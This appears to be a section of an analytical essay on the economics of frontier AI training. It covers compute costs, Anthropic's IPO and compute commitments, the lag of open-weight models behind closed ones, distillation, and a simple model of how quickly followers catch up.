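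Companies that depend on investors can also raise very large sums. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) priced its IPO at $83 a share and sold about 956 million shares itself, raising $79.4 billion before fees. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports another $26 billion from a private placement. But Anthropic already has plans for most of this money. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* puts its compute commitments at nearly $900 billion, and Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals alone will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, so the company needs to keep growing to pay for compute it has already ordered.

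It is fair to say that only a few companies can afford the largest runs. The number depends heavily on the size of the run, and the amount companies can afford rises each year. According to Epoch AI's cost model, the cost of final frontier runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, spending would grow by a factor of 5.5 in about two years. A company that now spends equally on RL and pretraining could then pay for ten times as much RL while keeping its pretraining spending the same. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data, shows somewhat slower growth recently. In July 2026, the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 had in 2023.

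Fewer companies supply the compute than use it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on press reports of OpenAI's accounts. A company that can afford the next step may prefer to sell computing power to a rival. SpaceXAI, for example, has enough chips for very large runs but rents some of them to Anthropic, for about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity.

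### How far behind the others are

If only the richest developers could reach high performance, models from companies with less compute should fall steadily further behind. Open-weight models, whose parameters can be downloaded, provide a rough test because many come from Chinese companies with much smaller compute budgets than the American leaders.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. The gap widened slightly, but these are averages over short periods, and the index has margins of error of several points. For instance, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5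 five months earlier.

The lag is longer on some specialised tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Interconnects says that the Capabilities Index and the comparisons by CAISI, a US government body, test coding with a simple set-up and a fixed token budget. Developers train their models to work in more elaborate coding tools, so both comparisons may overstate or understate the lag in everyday use.

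Developers behind the frontier have built models good enough to compete for economically valuable work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for such work, but that two newer open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that produced most of Anthropic's growth. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro gained 14 points on a coding benchmark from $2.6 million of RL. These results suggest that a developer doesn't need to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on RL to build a useful agent, but they don't show that these developers could have built one first.

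The open-weight lag also doesn't measure what a small organisation can achieve. Alibaba and Xiaomi are large companies, and even Z.ai spends hundreds of times as much on compute as a typical experiment in the studies above. The lag is evidence only that perhaps a dozen developers can stay within several months of the leaders.

### Cheaper RL for one skill

Smaller groups can afford RL if they want a model to do one kind of task well. At $3.99 per GPU-hour, Zeng and colleagues' extra training on 400 environments would cost about $4,400. At the same price, the RL run in the Qwen team's comparison on competition mathematics would cost about $72,000, and the distillation run about $7,200. A university group could pay for any of these runs. But each started from a base model that another organisation had paid to pretrain, and none produced a model that could match the leading models across many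 kinds of work.

A developer can also spread one RL run over several sites. Rollouts don't depend on one another, so chips in different data centres can generate them and send back the text, token probabilities and rewards. The main difficulty is sending the updated model to each site. A model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 64 gigabytes, which takes a little under a minute to send over a 10-gigabit connection and about nine minutes over a 1-gigabit one. These delays may be acceptable, since many recipes already tolerate slightly outdated copies of the model. A developer could then use older or scattered chips that are poorly suited to pretraining. This makes chips easier to find, but the run still needs at least as many GPU-hours, so the developer would still have to pay for a tenfold increase in compute.

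### How followers catch up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. They could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it saves more compute for the follower than for the leader.

The article finds little reason to expect followers to invent faster. A shortage of compute pushes researchers to be efficient, and DeepSeek's GRPO is one result. But developers need compute to test ideas, and the richest also hire many of the best researchers. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

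Copying has worked well in some cases. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Followers who know that an approach works can avoid spending money on approaches that don't. MiniMax's larger share of spending on final runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and both MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their methods.

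Companies that are behind benefit most from training on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and said MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax's exchanges may have contained about 100 billion tokens, while about 4 billion are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. At $15 per million tokens, the price Mechanize used in its estimate, 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million. Even allowing generously for failed attempts, the total would be much less than the cost of the RL behind a leading model.

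The savings from distillation have limits. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition, while smaller models distilled from it scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks while lacking knowledge that those benchmarks don't test. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argues that a model needs large-scale RL of its own to reason well across many environments. His view fits Liu and colleagues' finding that student models often learned less from a poorly matched teacher than from RL. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of several, but probably not ten.

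Patel goes further in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, arguing that open models catch up quickly because data drives most progress, and a follower can extract data from a public service but not training tricks or architectural details. The speed of catching up is weaker evidence for the importance of data than he suggests. Developers publish many of their tricks, and researchers take others with them when they change jobs, so followers could catch up quickly even if methods mattered more than data.

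### Could better methods alone explain the lag?

We can use a simple model to see how far behind a follower should be without copying anything from the leader's model. Suppose both use equally good methods and the follower always has 1/r of the leader's compute. Both multiply their compute by g each year, and better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of e each year. The follower reaches the leader's current level after

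ln r / ln(g × e)

years. With r = 10 and g = 4, the answer depends on e, and estimates of e vary widely. A 2024 study by Epoch AI researchers found that the compute needed for a given pretraining performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That gives an e of 2.8, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. Meta claimed a saving of more than ten times for Muse Spark's pretraining compared with a model from a year earlier. Companies have reason to choose flattering comparisons, and nobody has a comparable yearly figure for RL.

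| Yearly saving from better methods (e) | Expected lag with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 14 months |
| 2.8 times | 11 months |
| 5.3 times | 9 months |
| 10 times | 7 to 8 months |

A four-month lag would require e to be about 250, which is implausible, so the followers are probably also benefiting from the leaders' work, through distillation or by knowing which methods work. It is also possible that the leaders use their training compute less efficiently, or that open models do better on common benchmarks than their general ability would suggest. The lags of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity and furniture assembly are closer to what the model predicts.

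### Someone has to pay first

Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it can't replace spending at the frontier. If the leading companies stopped paying for larger RL runs, followers would lose much of their advantage and have to find the next improvement themselves. The leaders could also keep their best models for internal use or selected customers. Followers would then have less to train on and would probably fall further behind.

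Followers also reduce what a leader can earn from being first. At its October rate, Anthropic would take in about $27 billion in four months. In the first half of 2026, it kept 66% of revenue after paying for serving, partner fees and marketing, according to Tom's Hardware. At that margin, it would keep about $18 billion of the $27 billion. A $4 billion RL run would pay for itself within the four-month lag if it accounted for more than 22% of that $18 billion. Including experiments at Denain and Wu's ratios would raise the cost to between $18 billion and $42 billion, so the run would have to account for at least the full $18 billion.

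This calculation is too strict, because customers don't all leave when a cheaper model catches up, and experiments also help with later models. But it shows that how much a leader is willing to pay depends on how long its advantage lasts. If followers caught up much faster, even companies that could afford the next step might decide against it.

### The same level several months later

Reaching a level of performance first costs far more than reaching it later. Epoch AI's data on the Capabilities Index includes estimates of training compute for some models, so we can compare closed models with open ones that later got similar scores. The dollar figures again assume $2 million per 10²⁴ FLOP.

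| Closed model | Index score | Estimated cost | Later open model | Index score | Estimated cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 142.0 | $66 million | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 142.2 | $8 million | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | $132 million | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | $12 million | 6 months |
| Grok 4 | 147.4 | $1 billion | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | $12 million | 7 months |

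The savings range from about 8-fold to 86-fold. They compare only the final runs and exclude other development costs, and Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. It also thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so the last row exaggerates what a typical follower can save. The closed models may have abilities that the index doesn't measure, as the longer lags on specialised tests suggest.

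Even so, there seems to be a cheaper way to reach a level of capability that someone has already reached. Most organisations can download an open-weight model that another company has trained, instead of paying to train their own. This depends on developers continuing to release their models. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases, and that Meta has wavered between open and closed ones. It also expects the compute gap between American and Chinese developers to persist for at least two or three years, partly because of export controls on chips. If that gap widened, or if developers stopped releasing weights, users who can't afford to train their own models would have to wait longer for the same level of capability.
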